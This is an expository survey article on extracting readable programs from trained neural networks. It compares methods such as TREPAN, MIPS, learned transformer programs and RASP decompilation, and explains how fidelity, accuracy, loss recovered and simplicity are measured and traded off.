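# Fidelity versus simplicity when extracting programs from neural networks

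## What it means to extract a program from a network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, as El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado explain in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023). A training procedure usually sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the right ones. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine the network's output on every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried.

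Even a toy network has thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions. Reading the weights gives a person little idea of what the network does. An extracted program is an explicit, readable procedure derived from a trained network and meant to behave like it. It may be a decision tree, an automaton, a Python program or a set of rules such as "if x₁ is true, x₂ is false and x₅ is true, then answer yes".

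Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the idea to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine for extracting rules from a simple network inside an expert system. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik gave two reasons for doing this in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. People who rely on a system need to understand how it reaches its decisions, and a network may have picked up regularities in the data that scientists have not noticed. They argued for extracting a readable model from a network, rather than fitting one directly to the data, because on many problems networks do better on new cases than readable methods do, and extraction might keep some of that advantage. A programmer can also debug extracted code and sometimes prove things about it.

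### Four routes to a program

One route treats the network as a sealed box: put questions to it, then fit a program to the answers. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree this way. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests until it arrives at an answer. Ordinary tree learners run short of data as they go deeper, because every test splits the training examples into smaller groups. TREPAN gets round this by making up new inputs that satisfy all the tests higher in the tree, drawing each feature's value at random from a model of how that feature varies in the training data, and having the network label them. It considers at least 1,000 cases before it settles on a test. To decide where to grow the tree next, it scores each candidate point n by

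reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The point with the highest score grows first. So a disagreement on inputs that seldom come up gets a low score, and a tree with a size limit may never get round to it.

Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 tests and tried four datasets. The trees agreed with their networks on 95.9% of test cases for Congressional voting records, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for protein-coding regions in DNA, and 85.7% for promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on). On the protein-coding data, the trees averaged 10 tests. C4.5, a standard tree learner that used only the data, needed 155 and was slightly less accurate.

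Questions from outside show what a network answers and leave open how it gets there. The alternative is to read the internals. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for recurrent networks with a method named MIPS. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory, the hidden state h, from step to step:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ),  yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

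where xᵢ is the current input and yᵢ the current output. MIPS searches for a network that is as small as possible while still performing the task perfectly on test data, and simplifies its weights. Then it examines the hidden states. On tasks with bits or whole numbers these often bunch into clusters, which makes the network in effect a finite state machine: a device with a limited number of states and a lookup table for moving between them. For binary addition, some 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can encode two bits, and the two bits turned out to be the output digit and the carry.

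In the last step, MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the lookup table and writes them into a Python loop. For addition, it found the carrying method taught in school, in base 2. Michaud and colleagues proved with the verification tool Dafny that this program adds any binary numbers correctly, not only those in the test set. The proof is about the program, so it applies to the network only as far as the two agree.

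MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks by producing Python programs with perfect accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that the networks could learn perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures are failures of extraction. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries into the lookup table, so no simple formula fit. Others stored information in continuous quantities, which do not form clusters.

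A third route is to train a network whose design guarantees a readable program. The network is usually a transformer, the kind behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input. Attention layers move information between positions, and other layers compute on it. Normally, many pieces of information overlap in the same numbers. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead gave each variable its own slot, and each component of the network reads only the slots selected by an all-or-nothing pointer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) lays out this design in mathematical detail. Training works by small adjustments, which are impossible for an all-or-nothing choice, so it starts with probabilities over the options and sharpens them until one remains. The finished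 network translates mechanically into Python code that resembles RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute.

Training then becomes the difficult step. For many tasks, Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect program of this type by hand, but their method failed to learn it. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) also reports errors in learned programs that scored perfectly on sampled tests.

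Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, built on this design with the Discrete Transformer, whose slots hold single numbers. Its attention heads only copy values, and its arithmetic units normally take just two numbers each. After training, the extraction procedure checks whether each head looks a fixed number of positions back, or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. A formula-searching tool, PySR, finds an expression for each arithmetic unit. The procedure then works backward from the output, substituting as it goes. For the task of reporting whether the last two bits differ, the result simplifies to

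yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁,

which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Zhang and colleagues' programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot do. The worst result was an accuracy of 0.02, on the motion of a particle in a magnetic field. To keep programs short, the procedure drops any variable whose weight in the final sum falls below a threshold, so a little of the network's behavior can go missing even here.

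Neither design is useful for a network that already exists, because training a different model reveals little about what a deployed one does.

The newest way to extract a program is to give the network's weights to a language model. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of small networks. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues began repeating the experiments the next day, as described in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They gave Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a network that plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout, along with the game's rules and source code, and told them not to run the network. Each model wrote a Python version within about six minutes. Both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also showed that the network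 computes where the ball will land, moves the paddle there, and ignores the bricks.

That is about as faithful as anyone could ask, but Astra had written this network itself. It had designed a strategy and translated it into weights, only about 4% of them nonzero, so the network contained a program to find. With networks trained in the ordinary way, Astra recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed how the game works. For example, given a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, it mistook the action that whacks a mole for one that the player avoids.

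Ahmed (2026) found a similar limit with Claude Opus 5.5 and small image classifiers in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. The model did accurate arithmetic on individual layers, then guessed at meanings from datasets it knew. It mistook a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos.

Special training helps at a very small scale. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) taught a language model to simulate transformers of about 2,000 parameters from their weights. It reached 99% accuracy on networks it had not seen, but ordinary code had to chain the steps together. When the model had to simulate a block of several operations at once, its accuracy plateaued at 45%, roughly what it could score without looking at the block's weights. Simulating a network is also still some way short of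 producing a program that a person can read.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed what became the four standard criteria for judging an extracted program. Zhou gives the usual definitions. Fidelity, also called match accuracy, is the share of test inputs on which the program gives the network's answer. Accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct answer. Consistency is the degree to which programs extracted after separate training sessions classify the test inputs alike. Comprehensibility is measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. It developed into what is now usually called simplicity, meaning how short a program is or how easy it is to check.

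Write P(x) for the program's answer on an input x, N(x) for the network's and h(x) for the correct one. Then

fidelity = 1 − Pr[P(x) ≠ N(x)],

accuracy = 1 − Pr[P(x) ≠ h(x)].

The two formulas look nearly the same but can give quite different results. Suppose a network takes signals from three smoke detectors, A, B and C, and should sound an alarm when at least two have gone off. It has been trained badly and follows detector A alone, except that it stays silent when all three go off. Program 1 is "alarm if at least two detectors have gone off", and Program 2 is "alarm if A has gone off".

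| Detectors that have gone off | Correct answer | Network | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| C | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| B | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| B and C | alarm | silent | alarm | silent |
| A | silent | alarm | silent | alarm |
| A and C | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| A and B | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |
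| A, B and C | alarm | silent | alarm | alarm |

Program 1 is right in all eight rows and matches the network in five, so its accuracy is 100% and its fidelity is 62.5%. Program 2 is right in six rows and matches the network in seven, so its accuracy is 75% and its fidelity is 87.5%. A building manager who wants a working alarm should install Program 1, but an inspector who wants to know what the installed network will do learns much more from Program 2.

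The same thing happens with real data. On the promoter task, Craven and Shavlik's trees were correct on 87.6% of test cases but agreed with the networks on only 85.7%. Zhou explains that wherever the network makes a mistake, the program can copy it and lose accuracy, or correct it and lose fidelity. A program with perfect fidelity is as accurate as its network. Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* takes up Zhou's conclusion that nobody should try to compromise between accuracy and fidelity, and that the choice depends on whether the program is to replace the network or to help people understand it.

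### What the program leaves out

All of these percentages depend on the input distribution, which specifies how often each input occurs. The table above gives all eight combinations equal weight, but in a real building, all three detectors might go off together in only one reading out of 1,000. Program 2 would then agree with the network on 99.9% of readings.

Inputs are on distribution when they come from the same source, in the same proportions, as those used to fit and test the program, and off distribution when they do not. For a network that acts in an environment, such as a game player, there is more than one possible source. Bewley points out that the program's own moves lead it into situations the network would not have reached, so fidelity over the situations the network meets and fidelity over those the program meets are separate measures. Goworek and colleagues found that a Breakout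 network written by Claude Opus 5.5 translated exactly into rules for boards that can occur in play, but not for impossible boards.

The remainder is everything the network does that the program does not reproduce. For Program 2, it is the single row of the table where all three detectors go off and the network stays silent. The 99.9% figure measures how rarely that row comes up, not what the network does there, which in this invented case is to fail to sound the alarm for the worst fire. A longer program, "alarm if A has gone off, unless B and C have too", would match the network in every row. With three detectors, the extra clause adds little length, but a large network may need a great many such clauses.

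Anyone who plans to rely on an extracted program needs to know how much of the network's behavior it must reproduce, how to measure whether it does, and what behavior it leaves out. Answering the last question requires examining the network, because the program doesn't show what is missing.

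## How fidelity is measured on a known distribution

Match accuracy is measured on one set of test inputs, but users will run the program on others. For this reason, *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) distinguishes a tree's fidelity on a given set of examples, which can be counted directly, from its probabilistic fidelity, the chance that the tree and network agree on a new input from a distribution D. A test set only provides an estimate of that chance. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of tests. Interpreting it also requires knowing what counts as an answer.

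### Tokens and whole answers

A transformer often answers with a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits. If the answer has T tokens, then

agreement per token = average over inputs of (matching tokens ÷ T),

agreement per whole answer = Pr[all T tokens match].

Per-token and whole-answer match rates can differ widely. If each token matches 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-token answer matches in full only 37% of the time. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole-answer rate and counts a program as faithful if it matches on at least 90% of inputs.

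In October 2026, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke's *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* reported both kinds of score for networks with Friedman and colleagues' readable design. They trained 2,160 networks on nine small tasks. These are some of the results for the best network on each task:

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | 99.96% | 99.79% |
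| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| List values from most to least frequent | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

The table shows correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to matches with a network. Per-token scores also give credit for the easy parts of an answer. In "addition with hints", a letter (a, b, c and so on) before each digit marks its place, and a network gets credit for the letters even when it gets the digits wrong.

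### Wrong answers and unfaithful answers

Lee and colleagues saved a checkpoint of one addition network partway through training, when its choices were still blends of several options. This "soft" network got 90.50% of whole answers right. They then extracted a program from the checkpoint by replacing every blend with its leading option. On 5,000 examples, the program got the answer digits right 14.16% of the time.

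Both scores are accuracies, and Lee and colleagues did not report how often the program matched the soft network. Still, the scores put a limit on it. Whenever program and network give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the gap between their accuracies cannot exceed the share of inputs on which they disagree:

fidelity ≤ 1 − |accuracy of network − accuracy of program|.

Here that gives 1 − (0.9050 − 0.1416), or about 24%, if both scores cover the same mix of problems. However readable the program was, it described its network poorly.

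A small gap in accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right half the time have the same accuracy, yet they could disagree on every input. They must agree on most inputs when both are very accurate. If each is right on 99% of inputs, they agree on at least 98%.

A histogram task in the same study gives the opposite case, a program that is wrong but probably faithful. The task is to label each item in a list with the number of times it occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. One extracted program answered every sampled test correctly. Lee and colleagues then used a solver to search for errors and found that the program failed on a list of seven 4s, labeling each one 6 instead of 7. The code counts to seven correctly, but its last step chooses only among the labels 1 to 6 because no training example needed a 7.

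This is an error on the task but not a disagreement with the network, which has the same six labels and so cannot output seven either. Someone who found the fault by reading the program would be right to conclude that the network has it too.

Lee and colleagues also ran a sister network, with the same design but a different random start, on all 335,922 lists of one to seven items drawn from six symbols. It was wrong on 42 of them: all six lists with seven copies of one symbol, and 36 of the 216 lists in which the largest count was six. The missing label cannot explain those 36 errors, since six was an available label. After Lee and colleagues added more large counts to the training data, five retrained networks made no mistakes on any of the lists.

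### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a program disagreed with its network on 42 of these 335,922 lists, and that an investigator tested it on 2,000 lists drawn uniformly at random. The chance of missing every disagreement is

(1 − 42/335,922)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

So about 78% of such investigators would report perfect fidelity. Each would need to test about 24,000 lists to have a 95% chance of finding a disagreement.

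Normally nobody knows the true number of disagreements, and the investigator has to reason backward from a clean result. If program and network disagree on a share p of inputs, then n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no disagreements, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n. For 2,000 tests the limit is 0.15%, so the program and the network could still disagree on up to about 500 lists in a domain of 335,922.

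The Breakout programs that Goworek and colleagues obtained from language models matched the network in all 49,189 game states tested. If those states were independent draws, the disagreement rate would be below about one in 16,000. The bound is weaker if the test set includes multiple states from the same game, because each state closely resembles the one before it.

When a few tests do show disagreements, the investigator needs a different bound. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (2025) describes one for automata extracted from networks. The investigator chooses a target p, a margin γ and a permitted chance of error ε, and runs

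n = ln(1/ε) / (2γ²)

tests, rounded up. If at most a share 1 − p of them show a disagreement, the investigator accepts the automaton and claims a fidelity of at least p − γ. For 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, this takes 14,979 tests. With a target of 99%, up to 149 of them may disagree, and the claim is then a fidelity of at least 98%. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of tests.

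Both bounds assume that nobody used the test inputs to choose the program. An investigator who tries 1,000 candidate programs on the same tests, and keeps one that matches the network on all of them, may have found one that matched by chance. Allowing for this raises the bound from 3/n to about 9.9/n. The sample size required in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* likewise grows with the logarithm of the number of possible trees.

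The alternative to sampling is to check every input, but the time this takes grows quickly with input length. For a related counting task, Lee and colleagues used a solver that took about 100 minutes to check a program on all inputs of length seven, including the opening marker. At length eight, the solver had not finished after eight hours, and they ran the program on all 279,936 inputs instead.

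### Comparing probabilities

Match accuracy depends only on the top answer. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and two models with the same favorite may differ a good deal about the rest. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If N(y) and P(y) are the probabilities that network and program give to token y after some input, then

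KL = Σ N(y) ln [N(y) / P(y)],

summed over all tokens and averaged over test inputs. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit.

KL divergence and match accuracy can rank two programs in opposite orders. Suppose a network gives "yes" 51% and "no" 49%. Program A gives "yes" 49% and "no" 51%, so its top answer doesn't match the network's, but its KL divergence is only 0.0008. Program B gives "yes" 99% and "no" 1%, so its top answer matches, but its KL divergence is 1.57. Program B is better for predicting the network's answer, but it doesn't show how close the decision was, as Program A does.

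KL divergence changes smoothly, which makes it useful for finding programs as well as judging them. Huang and colleagues use it to decide which parts of a program to prune, then report the pruned program's match accuracy. But if a program gives all its probability to one answer, its KL divergence from the network is infinite whenever the network gives any other answer a nonzero probability. The average can also hide large differences on rare inputs, since a mean of 0.001 may come from tiny differences everywhere or from a large difference on one input in 1,000.

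Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often the choice between KL divergence and matching answers matters. They studied circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that are supposed to produce a particular behavior. Researchers test a circuit by running the network with every signal outside it replaced, a form of ablation. The replacement can be zero, the signal's average value, or its value on another input (resampling).

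Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated search methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score was worse at reproducing the model's behavior on new prompts.

Some of this is the ordinary difference between comparing probabilities and comparing top answers. The ablation also contributes, because it gives the components inside the circuit inputs they would not normally receive. Geng and colleagues also compared variants of a published circuit for completing acronyms, made by swapping some of its components for others from outside it. Choosing by KL score gave the worse circuit in 7.8% of pairs under resampling and in 33.8% when zeros replaced the missing signals. The average loss in agreement from a wrong choice rose from 4 to 25 percentage points. Restoring some of the original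 signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases of wrong choices. A fidelity score for part of a network therefore depends on what the experimenter did to the rest of the network.

### Loss recovered

Researchers who explain one part of a language model often report loss recovered. Loss here means the average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next), so lower is better. The researchers measure it for the intact model, for the model with the part ablated, and for the model with the explanation standing in for the part. Then

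loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_intact).

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an equivalent formula in which ablation replaces the activations with zeros, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same zero point. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This is far from a program, but the measure works the same way for any replacement for the original part.

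Loss recovered can be misleadingly high because of its zero point, the loss when a layer's output is replaced with zeros. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, built a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced one layer's output with the dictionary's reconstruction, loss recovered was 98.2%, but the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They explain that replacing the output with zeros damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores high.

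Measured fidelity depends heavily on the baseline. For example, suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0 and the model containing the explanation has a loss of 2.2.

| Zero point | Its loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model with a layer set to zero | 12.0 | 98% |
| A model that knows only how common each word is | 7.0 | 96% |
| A small but competent language model | 2.4 | 50% |

The explanation is the same in every row. Most of the gap between 12.0 and 2.0 comes from things any language model learns early, such as which words are common and which can follow which. An explanation that captures only these will score well.

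Three AI safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, debate this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* If the baseline is a model whose components output only their averages, GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over that baseline. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score a high percentage without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2. The skeptics roughly estimate that even against a baseline of simple word statistics, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement performs no better than GPT-3.5.

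Nanda accepts that this is a serious point but doubts that the missing percentage is all unexplained ability. Some of it may come from the ablation, which disturbs the rest of the network. Nanda also thinks GPT-4's advantage comes from a few crucial places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, not from being slightly better everywhere. If so, an average over all tokens is a poor test of whether an explanation covers those places. A stricter zero point, such as GPT-2's performance, would spread the scores out, but someone would still have to decide what score is high enough.

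Even an explanation with no content can get a perfect score. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains a single weight by describing when it matters. The test switches the weight off everywhere except where the description applies, and measures how much of the lost performance comes back. The description "always" leaves the weight on everywhere, so it recovers all of the lost performance without explaining anything about the weight. To exclude such cases, the procedure discards any description that applies to more than half of the text.

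### Agreement in mechanism

Two systems can give the same output on every input and still compute it differently. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that sort any list by different steps. A simpler example is the formula a + b − 2ab, which Zhang and colleagues extracted for telling whether two bits differ. For bits, (a − b)² always gives the same answer, so no test on bits could show which formula a network uses. But when a and b are both 0.5, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.

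Such ambiguity also arises in practice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research teams studied the same task and explained the same model with incompatible mechanisms, though both explanations appeared valid.

Researchers' basic test of an explanation of a network is to ablate a component it describes as important and see whether performance drops. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that a drop proves little by itself, because removing some other component might do just as much harm. Researchers therefore have to compare the drop with those caused by ablating random components and others from the same layer, on data they didn't use to choose the target. They also need a performance measure that can still fall. If a model already fails at a task, removing a component can hardly lower its accuracy.

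Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), tests a whole explanation at once. An explanation implies which internal signals are interchangeable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that only detects whether a number is even. Such a component's signal for 4 should work just as well when the input is 10.

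A fuller example is a network that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D computes whether either check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, the third number has no effect. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both first numbers are greater than 3, so the experimenter may replace A's signal on one input with its signal on the other. B's signals are not interchangeable, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. If the hypothesis treats a signal as irrelevant, the experimenter replaces it with the signal from a randomly chosen input.

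The algorithm works back from the output to the input, making all the permitted swaps together. The experimenter then measures the loss, which should hardly change if the hypothesis is right. The test is severe because, on the formal account in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), it interferes with every connection in the network, whereas an ordinary circuit test replaces only what lies outside the circuit.

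Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The broadest claim was that three attention heads deliver the results of the relevant checks, such as whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Two further claims described how those heads get their information. Combining the broad claim with just one of these recovered 88% of the loss in one case and 84% in the other, while combining all three recovered 72%. More detailed explanations permitted more swaps and scored lower. On "induction", continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in a text, a first hypothesis recovered 35% and a more complicated one recovered 86%.

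These percentages also have a baseline problem. Redwood set 0% at the loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels, which is worse than the loss from ignoring the input and always predicting the base rate. About 26% of the parenthesis strings were balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance gives a loss of 0.573. Under the explanation that recovered 72%, the network's loss was 1.22, largely because its predictions are extremely confident and add a lot of loss when the swaps make them wrong. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix describes the percentage as useful for comparing hypotheses but not very meaningful as a fraction.

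Shlegeris, one of the method's designers, later wrote that results like these had helped convince the team to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris thought the explanations scored badly because they were not very good.

False explanations can also score well. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* constructs a case where the task is to say whether two input bits differ. The network always returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, which corrects some of the network's errors and introduces as many new ones. The error rate stays at 50%, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though it predicts the wrong output for half of all inputs.

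Loss doesn't reveal the mistake because it compares outputs with the correct answers, not with the network's outputs. Checking each input separately or measuring match accuracy would expose it. Redwood's researchers preferred average loss because part of what a network does may be noise, and an explanation that had to reproduce every output would have to account for the noise as well.

Another kind of error goes undetected even when every input in the dataset is checked. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing gives a hypothesis about one feature the same score as the equivalent hypothesis about the other. Distinguishing them would require inputs from outside the dataset in which only one of the features appears.

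## How simplicity is measured and what it costs in fidelity

A fidelity score means little without a measure of how simple the program is. A program that copied out every weight of its network would have perfect fidelity, but nobody could read it. Useful programs fall between that extreme and "always answer no", which is about as readable as a program can be but describes few networks well.

### Rules, lines and bits

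Most researchers measure simplicity by counting the rules in a list, the tests in a tree or the lines of code. Counting is easy, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it gives an intricate item the same weight as a trivial one. They distinguish counting from description length, the number of bits needed to write down the whole explanation, and from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would generate the explanation. These measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

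Take the rule "alarm if at least two of the three smoke detectors have gone off". In a language that allows only plain "if this and that" rules, it becomes three rules, one for each pair of detectors, with six conditions in all. The compact version is an M-of-N rule, which applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measure such a rule by its length when written out in plain rules:

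M × (number of ways to choose M conditions from N).

A rule that requires two of three detectors can be triggered by three different pairs, so this measure gives it a complexity of 2 × 3 = 6. One rule extracted from an image classifier requires 5 of 13 conditions, which gives 5 × 1,287 = 6,435. A person can still apply that rule in a few seconds by counting, but checking every set of five conditions that triggers it means going through 1,287 sets. The right measure depends on what the reader plans to do with the program.

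A short program can hide complexity in the data it uses, such as a lookup table. "Find the input in table T and return the answer next to it" is one line long and can match any network exactly on a finite set of inputs, but T needs a row for every input. A matrix of learned numbers can hide complexity in the same way. Description length captures this complexity because it includes the bits in the table or matrix. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives rough formulas for it. A list of r rules with l conditions each takes on the order of r·l·log(r·l) bits. A network's description length is mainly the number of weights times the bits needed to store each one. By this measure, a long rule list can be more complex than the network it describes.

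### The frontier

Rao also supplies a formal version of the trade-off. For a network's function f and a length limit of k bits, define

ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any program no longer than k bits.

When error is the share of inputs on which the program and the network disagree, plotting 1 − ε_f(k) against k gives the fidelity-simplicity frontier. The curve never falls as k grows, because every program allowed under one limit is also allowed under a higher one.

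The badly trained alarm network makes a small example. It follows detector A, except that it stays silent when all three detectors go off. If all eight combinations are equally common, and simplicity means the number of conditions, the frontier looks like this:

| Conditions allowed | Best program | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never alarm | 62.5% |
| 1 | alarm if A | 87.5% |
| 2 | alarm if A | 87.5% |
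| 3 | alarm if A, unless B and C | 100% |

Adding the second condition doesn't improve fidelity, but adding the third makes the program exact. So fidelity can still improve after a flat stretch in the curve. Rao proves that returns diminish beyond some program length for smooth functions, but the program may already be exact at that length.

With real networks, nobody can search every program, so researchers plot the best ones they find. Odense and d'Avila Garcez look for the rule R that minimizes

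E(R) + β·C(R),

where E is the rate of disagreement with the network, C is the complexity of the rule on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, and β sets the price of complexity. For one unit in the image classifier, they got the 5-of-13 rule by ignoring complexity. A mild penalty gave a 3-of-4 rule with 1.7 times as many errors, and a heavy one gave a single condition with about five times as many. Written out in plain rules, the lengths are 6,435, 12 and 1.

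Simplifying the rules reduced fidelity even less for the last layer of a network that reads handwritten digits. The rules' average complexity fell from 0.7 to 0.06, while their agreement with the network fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%. The layer before it was much harder to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because many of its inputs are too weak individually to be included in a rule but have a significant effect together. Longer rules don't help if the rule language is poorly suited to what the network computes, and in one network they found no accurate rules for the last layer at any complexity.

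### Exact rules, and then fewer of them

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) instead starts with an exact program and then shortens it. It works on networks whose inputs are categories, such as red or yellow. Each hidden unit outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The method lists the combinations of categories that make each unit's sum positive, then combines the lists layer by layer until it reaches the output.

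Their worked example is a network with two hidden units that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its color and size. Both hidden units output 1 for red tomatoes that are medium or big, and 0 for all others. The output unit adds the two numbers, subtracts 1 and outputs "ripe" if the result is at least zero. The network is therefore equivalent to two rules, "red and medium" and "red and big".

Lal and Mithal applied the method to four standard datasets, using networks with hidden layers of six and three units. The full rule list gives the same answer as the network on every possible input, but it can be very long. The network that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 has 41 inputs and a total of 277 weights and constants, while its full rule list has 12,802 rules. At 32 bits per number, the network takes up 8,864 bits, less than one bit per rule. The list is this long partly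 because the method considers the features in a fixed order, which breaks broad rules into narrow ones.

To shorten the lists, Lal and Mithal kept only the rules that applied to at least one training example:

| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules kept | Fidelity on all test cases | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
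| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The income list lost 96% of its rules and hardly any fidelity. The nursery list lost only 38 rules, but on the cases the network gets wrong, the shortened list matches the network's answer only slightly more than half the time. The nursery network is wrong on about 1.2% of test cases, and these account for more than a third of its disagreements with the shortened list. Networks tend to go wrong where training examples are scarce, and Lal and Mithal dropped the rules that no training example had used.

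They conclude that users can safely prune such lists to make them easier to understand. The nursery and car results suggest that this depends on what the list is for. Someone debugging the network needs the cases where pruning reduced fidelity most. On the nursery network's errors, a simplified TREPAN tree, fitted to the network's outputs without using its internals, reached 87.5% fidelity, far higher than the pruned version of the exact list.

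### Decompiling a transformer

Huang and colleagues traced a frontier between fidelity and simplicity for networks much closer in design to a language model. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers, each on a single task such as sorting numbers or copying a string. They then decompiled the trained networks, or translated them into source code, and shortened the code.

The translation uses a dialect of the transformer language RASP. A program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Four operations build everything else:

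- "Select" scores how strongly each position attends to itself and the positions before it.
- "Aggregate" averages a variable over those positions, using the scores as weights.
- An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately.
- "Project" turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

These operations mirror the parts of a transformer, which makes an exact translation possible. Transformers repeatedly rescale the numbers at each position according to how spread out they are, a step called layer normalization. Huang and colleagues prove that if a fixed linear operation can replace this step without changing the outputs, a program in their dialect gives the same output as the network on every input.

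That program is very long, mostly because of its notation rather than anything the network learned. It has a separate variable for every path information can take through the network. With four attention heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a select line for every pair of variables it can use, which comes to 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines in the fourth layer alone. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines, while a network of this shape has only about three million weights.

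The next step is causal pruning. Every connection gets an adjustable gate, and closing the gate replaces the signal with a constant. Training tunes the gates and constants together to minimize

KL divergence from the original network + λ × number of connections kept.

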